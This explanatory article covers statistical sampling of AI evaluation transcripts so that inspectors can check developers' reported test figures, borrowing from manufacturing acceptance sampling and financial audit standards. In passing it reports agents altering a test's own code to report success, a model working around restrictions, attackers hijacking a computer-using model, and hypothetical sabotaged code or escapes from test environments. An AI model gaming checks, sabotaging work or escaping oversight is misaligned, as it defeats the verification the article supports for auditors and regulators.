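# Statistical sampling of AI evaluation records: how an inspector can check millions of transcripts against a developer's claims

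## Evaluation records, developers' claims and the arithmetic of sampling

Statistical sampling of AI evaluation records is a method of checking a developer's reported test results by reading a small, randomly chosen part of the records behind them. Developers test their models before and after release. They send a model harmful requests, give it coding jobs, plant malicious instructions in pages it will read, and record what it does. One model can go through hundreds of thousands or even millions of such tests, and outsiders mostly see the resulting percentages. A regulator or independent assessor who wants to check those percentages can't read every record, just as an auditor can't examine every invoice from a year, and reading only some of the records leaves some doubt. The amount of doubt depends on how many records the inspector reads and how the inspector chooses them, and it can be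 calculated with school algebra.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains several such percentages. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. Anthropic reports that the model, without product instructions, responded harmlessly to 94.67% of a set of plainly harmful requests. An automated attacker that tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. In the company's internal traffic, monitoring software detected the model working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it checked. Each of these is a summary claim, a figure or statement that a developer reports about many runs at once.

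### From test run to summary claim

A run is one attempt by an AI system at one test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the system receives before it acts, including the task, the rules and the tools it may use. During execution, the model writes something, often reasoning followed by a command. The command runs, and the result goes back to the model, which writes again. This loop may repeat a few times or several thousand. When it stops, a grader judges what the system has produced. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a set of software tests, or another language model with marking instructions. A transcript is the stored record of all this, including the grade.

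The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes open-source testing software called Inspect, which records each evaluation run in a log file. According to UK AISI's *eval logs* documentation page, the file holds the input, output, target answer and score for every sample (Inspect's term for a single attempt at a test item). A separate field holds the aggregate results that the software computes from those scores. The developer then turns these aggregates into summary claims, published as sentences and tables. The archive is the set of transcripts and scores that a developer gives an inspector from its runs.

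Each step discards information. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a pass looks the same whether an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) understood a software bug or copied the repair from the project's own history. The transcript still contains the lost detail, but transcripts are long. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a small exercise in which agents attempted 40 computer-security challenges ten times each. It produced 400 transcripts, each of which could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They call it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection.

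### Where the chain can break

First, a score can be wrong. A grader can mark a failure as a pass or a pass as a failure, and a record whose correct score differs from the recorded one is a discrepancy. Both kinds of error have been documented. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that altered a test's own code so that it reported success. They also list a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated the result of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict marking rule in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17%. On a test of dangerous skills, an understated score makes the model look safer than it is.

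A score can also be correct but mislabelled. Gray Swan, the outside firm whose attacker produced the 0.07% figure, found that it had labelled some runs in earlier system cards "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before answering. A changed default setting had switched reasoning on. Anthropic disclosed the mistake and published corrected results.

The next step is to do the arithmetic and copy the results into a report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, has a change log dated two days after publication that corrects the model's name on several figures and the effort setting at which the model had done best on one test. Such errors are embarrassing but easy to catch, because a computer can recount every score in an archive of any size and compare the result with the printed number. The inspector needs only the scores in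 machine-readable form and an exact definition of the figure. The definition matters because Gray Swan's two successes can correctly be reported as 0.07% of attempts or, since they fell in two of 14 scenarios, as 14% of scenarios.

Some runs take place but never reach the archive or the summary. The cause can be innocent. Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs before analysis, and UK AISI's *inspect log*, the manual page for Inspect's log commands, lists a command that excludes chosen samples of a finished log from its metrics. Whatever the cause, an inspector cannot find an omission by sampling the archive, because the archive is the sampling frame, the list from which the inspector draws.

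Sampling is therefore useful mainly for finding wrong scores, because finding one means reading a transcript and judging it. A language model could now read all the transcripts, and such automated readers, which Dubois and colleagues call scanners, are useful. But a scanner's verdict is another score, and it can be wrong in the same ways. Dubois and colleagues tell researchers to test a scanner against human labels and to include transcripts in which it found nothing, since those contain any problems it missed. Someone still has to decide how many transcripts to read for that test, and then read them.

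### An example archive

Suppose a developer gives an inspector 2,000,000 transcripts, in 40 test suites of 50,000 each. The developer's graders recorded 1,000 failures, a rate of 0.05%, and the developer claims that the true failure rate in these runs is at most 0.1%. A computer can confirm in minutes that the archive contains 1,000 recorded failures, but it cannot confirm that the other 1,999,000 runs were passes.

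A rate of 0.1% would be 2,000 failures. The archive could therefore hold another 1,000 failures wrongly scored as passes, and the claim would still be true, if only just. Those 1,000 hidden failures are the tolerable discrepancy, the largest amount of error that leaves the claim standing. With 1,001 the claim is false. (This takes the recorded failures to be genuine. If some of them were really passes there would be a little more room, so ignoring the possibility errs on the side of caution, and an inspector who cared could simply read all 1,000.)

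One reader spending ten minutes on each transcript would need about 170 working years to read the whole archive. The inspector therefore needs the smallest sample that is still likely to reveal hidden failures if there are enough of them to matter.

### How many transcripts to read

Write *p* for the share of transcripts that are discrepancies. At the limit, 1,000 in 2,000,000, *p* is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. (Using 1,001 instead would change the final answer by about six transcripts.) Draw one transcript at random, and the chance that it is not a discrepancy is 1 − *p*, or 0.9995. Draw a second, and the chance that neither is a discrepancy is 0.9995 × 0.9995. After *n* draws, the chance of having missed every discrepancy in the archive is

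(1 − *p*)^*n*

and the detection probability, the chance of finding at least one, is whatever remains. The inspector now decides how large a chance of missing everything is bearable. The usual choice is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For the example, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.000500125, which rounds up to 5,990 transcripts. That is about 0.3% of the archive, or half a year's work for the reader who spends ten minutes on each transcript.

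For small *p*, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*. Here that gives 6,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An inspector who has read *n* randomly chosen records and found no discrepancies can also use it to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the rate really is *p*, an inspector who reads 3/*p* records will find three discrepancies on average, and will find none about one time in twenty.

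The rule is used mostly in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes it as the regulators' way of setting an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact version, in which the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and use it to plan studies. Their example is a cancer drug that leaves up to 31% of patients with lasting hearing loss. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the protective treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate. Some AI safety claims involve rates thousands of times lower, which require proportionally larger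 samples. To support a figure like "less than 0.01%" by fresh reading alone, an inspector would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen completions and find no hits.

The table gives the detection probability in the example archive for several sample sizes and several numbers of hidden failures.

| Transcripts read | 100 hidden failures | 1,000 hidden failures | 10,000 hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
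| 100 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 14% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 5,990 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 9,210 | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A few hundred transcripts will expose a grader that is badly broken. They say very little about a claim of 0.1%.

### Why the size of the archive hardly matters

The formula above contains no *N*, the number of transcripts in the archive. Strictly it describes an inspector who puts each transcript back before drawing the next, and a real inspector does not read the same transcript twice. The correction is easiest to see from the side of the discrepancies. If the inspector reads *n* of *N* transcripts, any particular discrepancy escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. With *D* discrepancies, the chance that all of them escape is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Set that to 0.05 and solve:

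*n* = *N* (1 − 0.05^(1/*D*))

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann give this formula in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* for nuclear inspections, where the items are containers of nuclear material. The formula is a very good approximation, but it is not exact because the escapes are not quite independent of one another. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, checked the version that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses and found that its sample size was never more than three items above the exact answer in any case relevant to safeguards.

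For the example archive the formula gives 5,983, seven fewer than before. At the same discrepancy rate of one in 2,000, an archive of 20,000 transcripts needs a sample of about 5,180, one of 200,000 needs 5,900, and one of 20 million needs 5,990. The largest of these archives is a thousand times the size of the smallest, but its sample is only about 16% larger.

A table in IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard for checking traded plants for pests, shows the same pattern. To detect infestation of 0.1% with 95% confidence, an inspector needs to sample 2,588 units from a consignment of 10,000 and 2,972 from a consignment of 200,000 or more. Similarly, a cook tasting well-stirred soup needs one spoonful whether it comes from a saucepan or a cauldron, because the spoonful's reliability depends on how much is in the spoon.

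IPPC warns that sampling fixed proportions gives inconsistent results, despite the strong intuition that a fair check should cover some fixed share of the records, say 1%. In the example, 1% of the full archive is 20,000 transcripts, which would almost certainly detect a discrepancy rate of one in 2,000. But 1% of a single suite is 500 transcripts, which would have a 22% chance of detecting the same rate.

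Checking each suite separately requires many more transcripts than checking the archive as a whole. A suite of 50,000 is small compared with the archive, but it needs a sample of about 5,650 to give the same assurance at the same rate. If a developer made a separate claim about each of 40 suites, the inspector would have to treat them as strata (groups sampled one by one) and read 226,000 transcripts. That is nearly 40 times the sample of 5,990 that supports a conclusion about the whole archive.

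### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the procedure detects failures. If the archive holds 1,000 or more hidden failures, an inspector who draws 5,990 transcripts at random and reads them correctly will find at least one at least 95 times in 100. Correspondingly, IPPC says that, on average, 5% of the consignments that should fail will get through.

The chance that a developer who passes the inspection told the truth depends on how common false claims were to begin with, so it is not necessarily 95%. If 20 of 100 archives contain 1,001 hidden failures each and the other 80 contain none, on average one bad archive passes along with the 80 clean ones, and one pass in 81 is wrong. If 80 archives are bad and 20 are clean, the same inspection lets through an average of four bad archives along with the 20 clean ones, and one pass in six is wrong.

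A clean sample also does not show that there are no hidden failures. Carter and Woolson caution against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial found no harm. In the example archive, a sample of 5,990 transcripts would have only a 26% chance of including at least one of 100 hidden failures, and a 0.3% chance of including the failure if there were only one. This is not a problem for a claim about a rate, because one failure in two million does not make the claim false. But some failures in AI tests, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, matter even if they happen once, and random sampling is a poor way to find them.

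*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, uses the term sampling risk for the uncertainty that comes from reading only some of the records. It divides this risk into incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. Incorrect acceptance means the sample looks fine but the accounts are materially wrong, and incorrect rejection is the reverse. The 5% in the example is a limit on incorrect acceptance. Incorrect rejection also needs care, because finding one discrepancy does not prove the claim false. If the archive held 50 hidden failures, the true rate would be 0.0525%, well within the developer's claim, but a sample of 5,990 would still turn up at least one of them about 14% of the time. An inspector who finds one no longer has a clean result and has to read more transcripts before concluding anything about the 0.1%.

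### Random selection

Every number so far depends on each transcript having had the same chance of selection. In practice, the inspector numbers the transcripts from 1 to 2,000,000 and selects the sample with a random number generator after the developer has handed over the archive and can no longer change it.

When transcripts are drawn at random from the whole archive, the chance of finding a hidden failure doesn't depend on where the failures are. All 1,000 might be in one suite with a faulty grader, and 5,990 random draws would still have the same 95% probability of finding at least one. An inspector who instead picked one suite at random and read 6,000 transcripts from it would have a 1 in 40 chance of picking the right suite, which reduces the probability of detection to 2.5%. If the developer chose the suite, that probability could be zero.

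Standards differ on whether an inspector can just scroll around and open transcripts here and there. IPPC calls this haphazard sampling and holds that no statistical inference can rest on it, because people have habits of choice they don't notice. PCAOB lists haphazard selection next to random selection as a way to get a representative sample, and lets auditors evaluate the result by professional judgement. The two bodies use samples for different purposes. An auditor with other evidence about the same accounts may be able to do without a calculated probability, but an inspector who wants to put "95%" in a report needs one, and the formula doesn't apply to transcripts picked by scrolling.

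Evaluators choose many of the transcripts they read deliberately rather than at random, because an experienced reader will find more faults that way. Dubois and colleagues suggest opening successful runs that were suspiciously short, runs that hit a limit, and runs where the system solved hard tasks and failed easy ones. But transcripts chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common the faults are. Anthropic reports that experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts for its September alignment assessment, "sampled by a variety of means", while the company generated tens of thousands. If 500 of them had been a random sample with no discrepancies, the rule of three would have put the discrepancy rate below 0.6%. The rule can't give a limit for a sample selected by mixed methods. Anthropic also had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of that assessment, and the model reported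 that the quantitative claims it spot-checked matched the underlying data. The published review doesn't give the number of claims checked or how the model picked them, so readers can't work out which errors the spot check would have caught.

A random draw also has to be final. IPPC forbids repeating a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. A developer with exactly 1,000 hidden failures has a 5% chance of a clean sample in one draw, but a 40% chance of at least one clean sample in ten draws.

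### Reader error

Under the formula, a discrepancy counts as found once it is in the sample, but a person still has to recognise it. Auditors class such mistakes as nonsampling risk, and PCAOB notes that an auditor who fails to recognise errors in the documents would miss them even after examining every item. For transcripts, the plainer term is reader error, a wrong judgement about a record the reader examined.

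If misses are scattered, a larger sample compensates for them. The IPPC includes this adjustment in its method as "efficacy of detection", and its example is an inspector who spots the pest in 80% of the infested units examined. At that rate, *p* for the archive becomes 0.8 × *p*, and the sample rises from 5,990 to about 7,490. A reader who catches half the discrepancies needs a sample of about 11,980.

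A larger sample can make up for scattered misses, but not for a kind of failure that readers never recognize. Suppose, for instance, that the hidden failures are all sabotaged code that looks like an honest bug, and the readers do not know the signs. Their detection rate for these failures is zero, so they would produce the same clean report after reading two million transcripts as after reading 5,990.

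Readers can also mistake good transcripts for failures. In a sample of 5,990, an archive with the highest discrepancy rate the claim allows would yield three genuine discrepancies on average. A reader who wrongly flags one good transcript in a thousand would add about six false ones, so the inspector would need a second, independent reading of every flagged transcript before relying on the count.

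The PCAOB says planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. That may be true for invoices, where a document usually shows whether a sum is right, but whether a model's answer "facilitated harm" is a more subjective question. Dubois and colleagues expect human raters to disagree often on subjective features like harmfulness, so they want several raters per transcript. An inspector can calculate the sampling risk before opening the first transcript, but measuring the readers' error rate requires a separate test with transcripts whose correct scores are already known.

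## Acceptance sampling in manufacturing

An inspector needs a rule for what to do after finding a discrepancy. The inspector should choose that rule before reading any transcripts, because afterwards it's too easy to pick one that gives the preferred answer. Manufacturers have used such rules for about a century. In acceptance sampling, a producer offers a batch of similar items, called a lot. The inspector draws a random sample, counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on that count.

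Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone system. Dodge later recalled "great pressures to save money" (reprinted in the American Society for Quality's *Harold F. Dodge*). *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) treats sampling as an economic problem. The buyer states what percentage of defects makes a lot bad and what chance of accepting a bad lot is tolerable. Many combinations of sample size and permitted number of defects meet those terms, and the producer uses the one that needs the least inspection. If a lot fails, every remaining item in it is inspected, so a producer's inspection costs soon grow large if quality slips.

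The US military adopted acceptance sampling for bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Reading a transcript doesn't destroy it, so cost is the only obstacle to reading them all.

### Two plans for the same buyer

A sampling plan has a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the lot to pass. Reading 5,990 transcripts and rejecting the developer's claim at the first discrepancy would be a plan with an acceptance number of zero.

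Suppose a buyer wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a lot with 2% defects. The inspector can examine 149 items and allow no defects, or examine 236 and allow one. If the lot is large and a share *p* of it is defective, it passes the 149-item plan with probability

(1 − *p*)^149

and the 236-item plan with probability

(1 − *p*)^236 + 236*p*(1 − *p*)^235

The extra term is the chance of exactly one defect, which could be any of the 236 items.

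| Defects in the lot | Lots that pass: 149 items, none allowed | Lots that pass: 236 items, one allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 67% |
| 1% | 22% | 32% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

A graph of either column against the defect rate is that plan's operating characteristic curve. The chance of accepting a lot at the buyer's limit is the consumer's risk, here about 5% under both plans. The chance of rejecting a lot of the producer's normal quality is the producer's risk. For a producer who normally runs at 0.1% defects, it is 14% with 149 items and 2% with 236. (Auditors call the same two mistakes incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection.)

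The curve for 236 items is steeper, meaning that more of the very good lots pass and fewer of the very bad ones do. But the inspector has to examine 87 more items.

An inspector has the same choice with the example archive, where the limit is one hidden failure in 2,000 transcripts. The inspector can read 5,990 transcripts and allow no discrepancies, or read about 9,490 and allow one. If the archive held only 50 hidden failures, the second plan would cut the developer's risk of rejection from 14% to about 2%.

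### What zero-defect plans cost

Regulators and large buyers often prefer plans with an acceptance number of zero. These plans need the smallest sample for a given consumer's risk. They are also easier to defend in public, because officials don't have to explain why they passed a lot after finding a defect in it. The aerospace standard AS9138 uses zero-defect plans and presents them as shifting attention from the producer's risk to the consumer's. A critic in Quality Digest objects that most of its plans protect the consumer less well than the older military tables do at the defect level those tables target. An acceptance number of zero guarantees little by itself. If the inspector examines only 50 items and allows no defects, 36% of lots in which 2% of items are defective will pass.

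Allowing no defects in the sample keeps the sample small, but it fails more lots from good producers, and inspecting those lots in full can take more work than the small sample saves. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give an example with lots of 1,000 pieces, a producer whose defect rate is 0.45%, and a buyer willing to take a 10% risk of accepting a lot with 3% defects. With no defects allowed, the sample is only 75 pieces, but 28.7% of the lots fail and need full inspection, which brings the average to 340 pieces inspected per lot. With two defects allowed, the sample is 170 pieces, but only 4.2% of the lots fail and the average drops to 205.

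The effect is stronger with evaluation records because the lots are so large. Suppose a suite of 50,000 transcripts has a discrepancy rate of 0.1%, and a suite that fails must be read in full. An inspector would then read an average of about 7,050 transcripts under the 149-item plan, which allows no discrepancies, and 1,420 under the 236-item plan, which allows one. If all 40 suites in the example archive had the same discrepancy rate, the chance of all 40 passing would be 0.3% under the first plan and 38% under the second.

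A reader's mistake can also fail a clean suite under a zero-defect plan. Dodge and Romig assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect, and they don't consider inspectors who see defects that aren't there. A reader who wrongly flags one good transcript in a thousand would fail 14% of clean suites under the 149-item plan. Flagged transcripts therefore need a second reading under a zero-defect plan, and developers will have good reason to dispute each flag.

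### Stopping early

Double sampling can reduce the average number of items inspected. The inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has few enough defects, rejects it if there are too many, and draws a second sample if the result falls in between. For the buyer with the 2% limit, the inspector could start with 160 items, accept the lot if there are no defects, and reject it if there are two or more. After exactly one defect, the inspector would examine another 124 items and accept the lot if none were defective. The consumer's risk is still 5%, and 97% of lots with 0.1% defects pass. The average sample for such lots is about 177 items instead of 236. US rules for inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, include a double sampling plan with 228 containers in the first sample and 288 in the second. A lot that reaches the second stage passes if the 516 containers have three defects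 or fewer in total.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald extended this idea to a test that allows a decision after every item. The inspector keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad divided by their probability if it is good. If a bad lot has 2% defects and a good lot has 0.1%, each defect multiplies the ratio by 20 (2% divided by 0.1%), and each good item multiplies it by about 0.981 (98% divided by 99.9%). The inspector accepts the lot when the ratio falls below one fixed limit and rejects it when the ratio rises above another.

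Wald's approximate limits come from the two risks. For a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of 2%, the lower limit is 0.05/0.98, or about 0.051, and the upper limit is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. A lot then passes after 155 good items in a row. One defect adds about 156 good items to that requirement, and the lot fails if two defects appear in the first 112 items. Deciding on a lot with 0.1% defects takes about 180 items on average. A lot with 5% defects fails quickly, because the second defect appears on average at the 40th item.

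Factories often avoided such schemes because someone had to go back to the warehouse for more items. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989) tells US defence inspectors to weigh the smaller average sample against the administrative difficulty. Drawing another transcript from a file is easy, so sequential tests suit evaluation records well. Election officials already use related tests to audit reported results.

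### The standards in use today

The wartime tables grew into the MIL-STD-105 series, which has two main descendants. The American one is Z1.4, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (ASQ, 2003). The international one is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), now in its third edition. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), the 2003 American text is still current, and a revision is planned to follow ISO's.

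Under the military standard, an inspector uses the lot size and a chosen level of strictness to find a code letter in these tables. The inspector then uses the code letter and an acceptance quality limit (AQL) to look up the sample size and acceptance number. ASQ defines the AQL as the worst tolerable average quality from a process that supplies lot after lot. It adds that an AQL gives the supplier no right to pass on items known to be defective.

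A lot can pass inspection with a defect rate well above the AQL, though people often misread the AQL as a ceiling. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) warns that a plan with an AQL of 1% may pass half the lots that are 10% defective. For an AQL of 0.1%, the smallest sample in the military tables is 125 items with no defects allowed. That plan would pass about 69% of lots with 0.3% defects, three times the AQL, and about 5% of lots with 2.4% defects. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its records "passed inspection at an AQL of 0.1%" when the real error rate was several times higher.

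The buyer is protected mainly by rules that change the inspection as results accumulate. Under the military standard, inspection starts at a normal level. If two of any five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the inspector moves to tightened inspection, which usually means the same sample size with a lower acceptance number. Five passes in a row restore normal inspection. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer has fixed the cause. If ten lots in a row pass with few defects and production is steady, the inspector can move to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples. One failure ends reduced inspection. Z1.4 keeps nearly all of these rules but has a different one for ending inspection. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, the ISO scheme allows reduced inspection once a running score reaches 30.

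ISO's new edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which randomly chosen lots from qualifying producers go uninspected. It describes the purpose of the whole scheme as "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep quality up.

All of this assumes a long series of lots. Under both American standards, a user with an isolated lot consults the operating characteristic curves to find a plan with a stated consumer's risk. A developer's archive is an isolated lot when an inspector first examines it, so an AQL is the wrong starting point.

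### Deming's objection

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the war, thought acceptance sampling was a waste of money. According to Baudin, Deming's book *Out of the Crisis* (1986) argued that it guaranteed some customers would get defective products. Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of letting one defect through, and said the buyer should inspect everything if the share of defects is higher than this ratio and nothing if it is lower.

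The argument depends on a stable process, in which every item has the same known chance of being defective, independently of the others. An inspector who checks a sample from such a process learns nothing about the remaining items, just as ten tosses of a coin known to be fair don't help predict the eleventh. The same decision, to inspect or not, is therefore right for every unexamined item. Suppose reading a transcript costs $10 and one in 2,000 contains a discrepancy. Each discrepancy then costs $20,000 to find, on average. If a missed discrepancy does more than $20,000 of harm, the inspector should read all two million transcripts, for $20 million. Otherwise, the inspector should read none.

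Dodge and Romig had conceded much of this in 1929. They wrote that a producer could often safely do without inspection if quality stayed constant apart from chance variation. But people and machines fail from time to time, and quality then deteriorates, gradually or suddenly. Sampling is worthwhile when nobody knows whether the defect rate has changed. An inspector of AI evaluations starts with similar uncertainty, because the discrepancy rate is itself in dispute. Deming's formula also counts the harm from each defect separately, whereas a regulator mostly wants to know whether the failure rate exceeds the claimed limit. In the example archive, a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% becomes false at the 1,001st hidden failure.

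Deming's earlier work supports sampling for this purpose. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) separates enumerative studies, which estimate how many units in a fixed list belong to some class, from analytic studies, which guide action on the process that will make future units. Pricing an existing inventory is an enumerative problem. Checking a claim about two million finished test runs is also enumerative, and a random sample is a sound way to do it. Predicting how the developer's next model will behave is an analytic problem, which even a perfect count of those runs would not solve.

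Deming's advice is strongest where defects are extremely rare. Baudin considers a supplier with three defects in the last million parts who delivers 1,000 more. Without inspection, the delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding them all good raises that chance to 99.7%. Baudin would rather build automatic checks of every part into production and treat any defect that gets through as a sign that the process has changed.

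### Transcripts as lots

The military standard lists "data or records" among the things its sampling plans can cover, so evaluation archives are a plausible use for them. The difficult part is deciding what counts as a lot. Under the standard, a lot should consist of items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. For discrepancies, the conditions that matter are those that produce wrong scores: the grader, its instructions, the test suite and the model being graded. A natural lot is therefore the set of records from running one suite on one model version with one grader. The example archive would contain 40 lots, and the next model version would add 40 more.

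The inspector could then tighten inspection according to a developer's record. Suppose the inspector normally reads 236 transcripts per suite and allows one discrepancy. After two failed suites among any five in a row, the inspector still reads 236 but allows none. This lowers the chance of passing from 32% to 9% for a suite with 1% discrepancies, and from 98% to 79% for one with 0.1%. Under tightened inspection, a developer at 1% would almost certainly fail five suites before passing five in a row, and the inspector would then stop accepting that developer's suites on the basis of samples. A developer at 0.1% would still have about a 16% chance of being cut off this way, which is high enough that the inspector should examine the causes of the failures as well as count them.

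The switching rule works only if the normal plan is lenient enough. If the plan allows one discrepancy, a developer whose 40 suites all have a discrepancy rate of 0.1% has about a 7% chance of triggering tightened inspection somewhere in the archive. If the plan instead sampled 149 transcripts and allowed none, that chance would be 84%, and tightened inspection would be of very little use in identifying careless developers.

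Two rules from the defence standards apply well to AI evaluations. The 1989 rules count only a lot's original inspection, so a developer could not erase a failure by regrading the suite and submitting it again. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US defence standard, requires the producer to correct the cause of the defects and pass five lots in a row before normal inspection resumes. A developer with a faulty grader would therefore have to repair it and regrade every suite it had graded. But tightening inspection when a developer voluntarily reports an error would be a mistake, because developers would soon learn to report fewer errors.

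### An unstable process and a producer who arranges the lot

The switching rules use the results from past lots to decide how closely to inspect the next one, which makes sense only if the process stays much the same. ISO intends its standard for a series of lots from one producer using one production process, and tells users to apply it separately to each process. AI developers often change models, graders and test settings. In one small example, a changed default led Gray Swan to mislabel some of its runs. At six model versions a year, a single suite would take 20 months to get the ten passes needed for reduced inspection, and by then little of the original process might remain.

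Reduced inspection is especially risky after a change to the model or grader. Suppose an inspector has cut the sample from 236 transcripts to 94 because of a developer's good record, still allowing one discrepancy, and a grader update then raises the discrepancy rate from 0.1% to 2%. The first suite with the higher rate would have a 44% chance of passing, compared with 5% under normal inspection. The military standard requires a return to normal inspection when production becomes irregular. Inspectors should do the same when the model or grader changes, whatever the developer's record.

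The producer's control over the lots is a separate weakness. Under the military standard, the contractor identifies the lots. Suppose one suite of 50,000 transcripts contains 1,000 discrepancies, a rate of 2%. Inspected alone, the suite would pass the 236-transcript plan 5% of the time. If the developer combines it with 19 clean suites into a lot of a million, the rate falls to 0.1% and the lot passes 98% of the time. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the sample represents the combined lot rather than each suite.

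Dodge and Romig advise sampling each part of a lot in proportion when quality may vary between parts. That wouldn't help much here, because only about 12 of the 236 transcripts would come from the bad suite, and those 12 would contain an average of 0.25 discrepancies in total. Instead, the inspector has to define the lots before seeing any scores and match them to the developer's claims. If the developer reports a figure for each suite, each suite is a lot. This protects only against groupings that favor the developer. A producer who hides defects on purpose can also choose where to put them and how to disguise them. Nuclear inspectors, who have to plan for such a producer, use different methods.

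## Financial audit sampling

Unlike factory inspectors, who count every defective item as one defect, auditors have to ask how many dollars are wrong as well as how many entries, because one invoice may be wrong by $5 and the next by $5 million. They have developed a way of sampling that takes dollar amounts into account. They also have rules for records that nobody can examine and for errors that the company describes as one-offs, both of which an inspector of transcripts is bound to encounter.

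According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), many audits before the twentieth century covered every transaction, and auditors turned to samples as companies grew. In 1955 the institute published the testing plans that several accountants had drawn up for the same case, and found no clear pattern in how much sampling they thought necessary. The institute first declared statistical sampling acceptable in 1962.

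### An audit sample from start to finish

The international standard on audit sampling is ISA 530. Irish auditors follow IAASA's version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022). Its steps are nearly the same as those in the PCAOB's AS 2315. The AICPA guide illustrates these steps with a fictional auditor, Jones, who checks the $4.25 million that 1,100 customers owe an electrical supply company.

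Jones first has to define the population and decide what counts as a misstatement. IAASA gives the example of a payment credited to the wrong customer, which may not count in a test of the total owed because the total is still right. Similarly, a failure filed under the wrong test suite makes the failure rates of two suites wrong but leaves the archive's overall failure rate unchanged. Whether it is a discrepancy depends on which rate the developer has claimed. The auditor also needs evidence that the population is complete.

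An error in the accounts is material if it is large enough to influence people who rely on them. Auditors set the tolerable misstatement for any one sample below that size, because small errors in different accounts add up and some escape detection. Jones sets it at $130,000. The example archive's limit of 1,000 hidden failures includes no such margin. An inspector allowing for 250 failures missed in other ways would have to lower the limit to 750, which would raise the sample from 5,990 transcripts to 7,988.

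Five customers owe more than $50,000 each. Jones checks all five, since an error in any of them could be large by itself, and splits the remaining balances into two groups. He samples 73 of the 250 balances of $3,000 or more and 37 of the 845 smaller ones, dividing the sample roughly in proportion to the money in each group.

IAASA accepts selecting items with random numbers, or taking every 50th item from a random start if the records have no pattern that repeats at the same interval. Transcripts can have such a pattern. If a developer ran each task 50 times and stored the attempts in order, every 50th transcript would be the same numbered attempt at each task. IAASA also warns against block selection, which means taking a run of neighbouring records, such as every transcript from one afternoon, because neighbouring records tend to be similar.

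Jones writes to all 115 customers to confirm what they owe. Ninety reply, and he verifies the remaining 25 by other means. Three balances are overstated, by a total of $8,050. He then projects the errors to the accounts he did not check. The sample from the larger balances contained 29.56% of that group's dollars, so its $6,300 of errors becomes about $21,300. The sample from the smaller balances contained 5% of the dollars, so $750 becomes $15,000. The other $1,000 of error was in the group he checked in full, so it needs no projection. The total is about $37,300, far enough below $130,000 for Jones to accept the accounts.

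Auditors must judge whether the projected error is far enough below the tolerable misstatement. The PCAOB considers a projected error of $10,000 reassuring when the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, but if the projection is close to the limit, the auditor may have to conclude that the true error could exceed it. If the sample fails, the auditor can ask management to look for further errors and correct them, or can do more testing.

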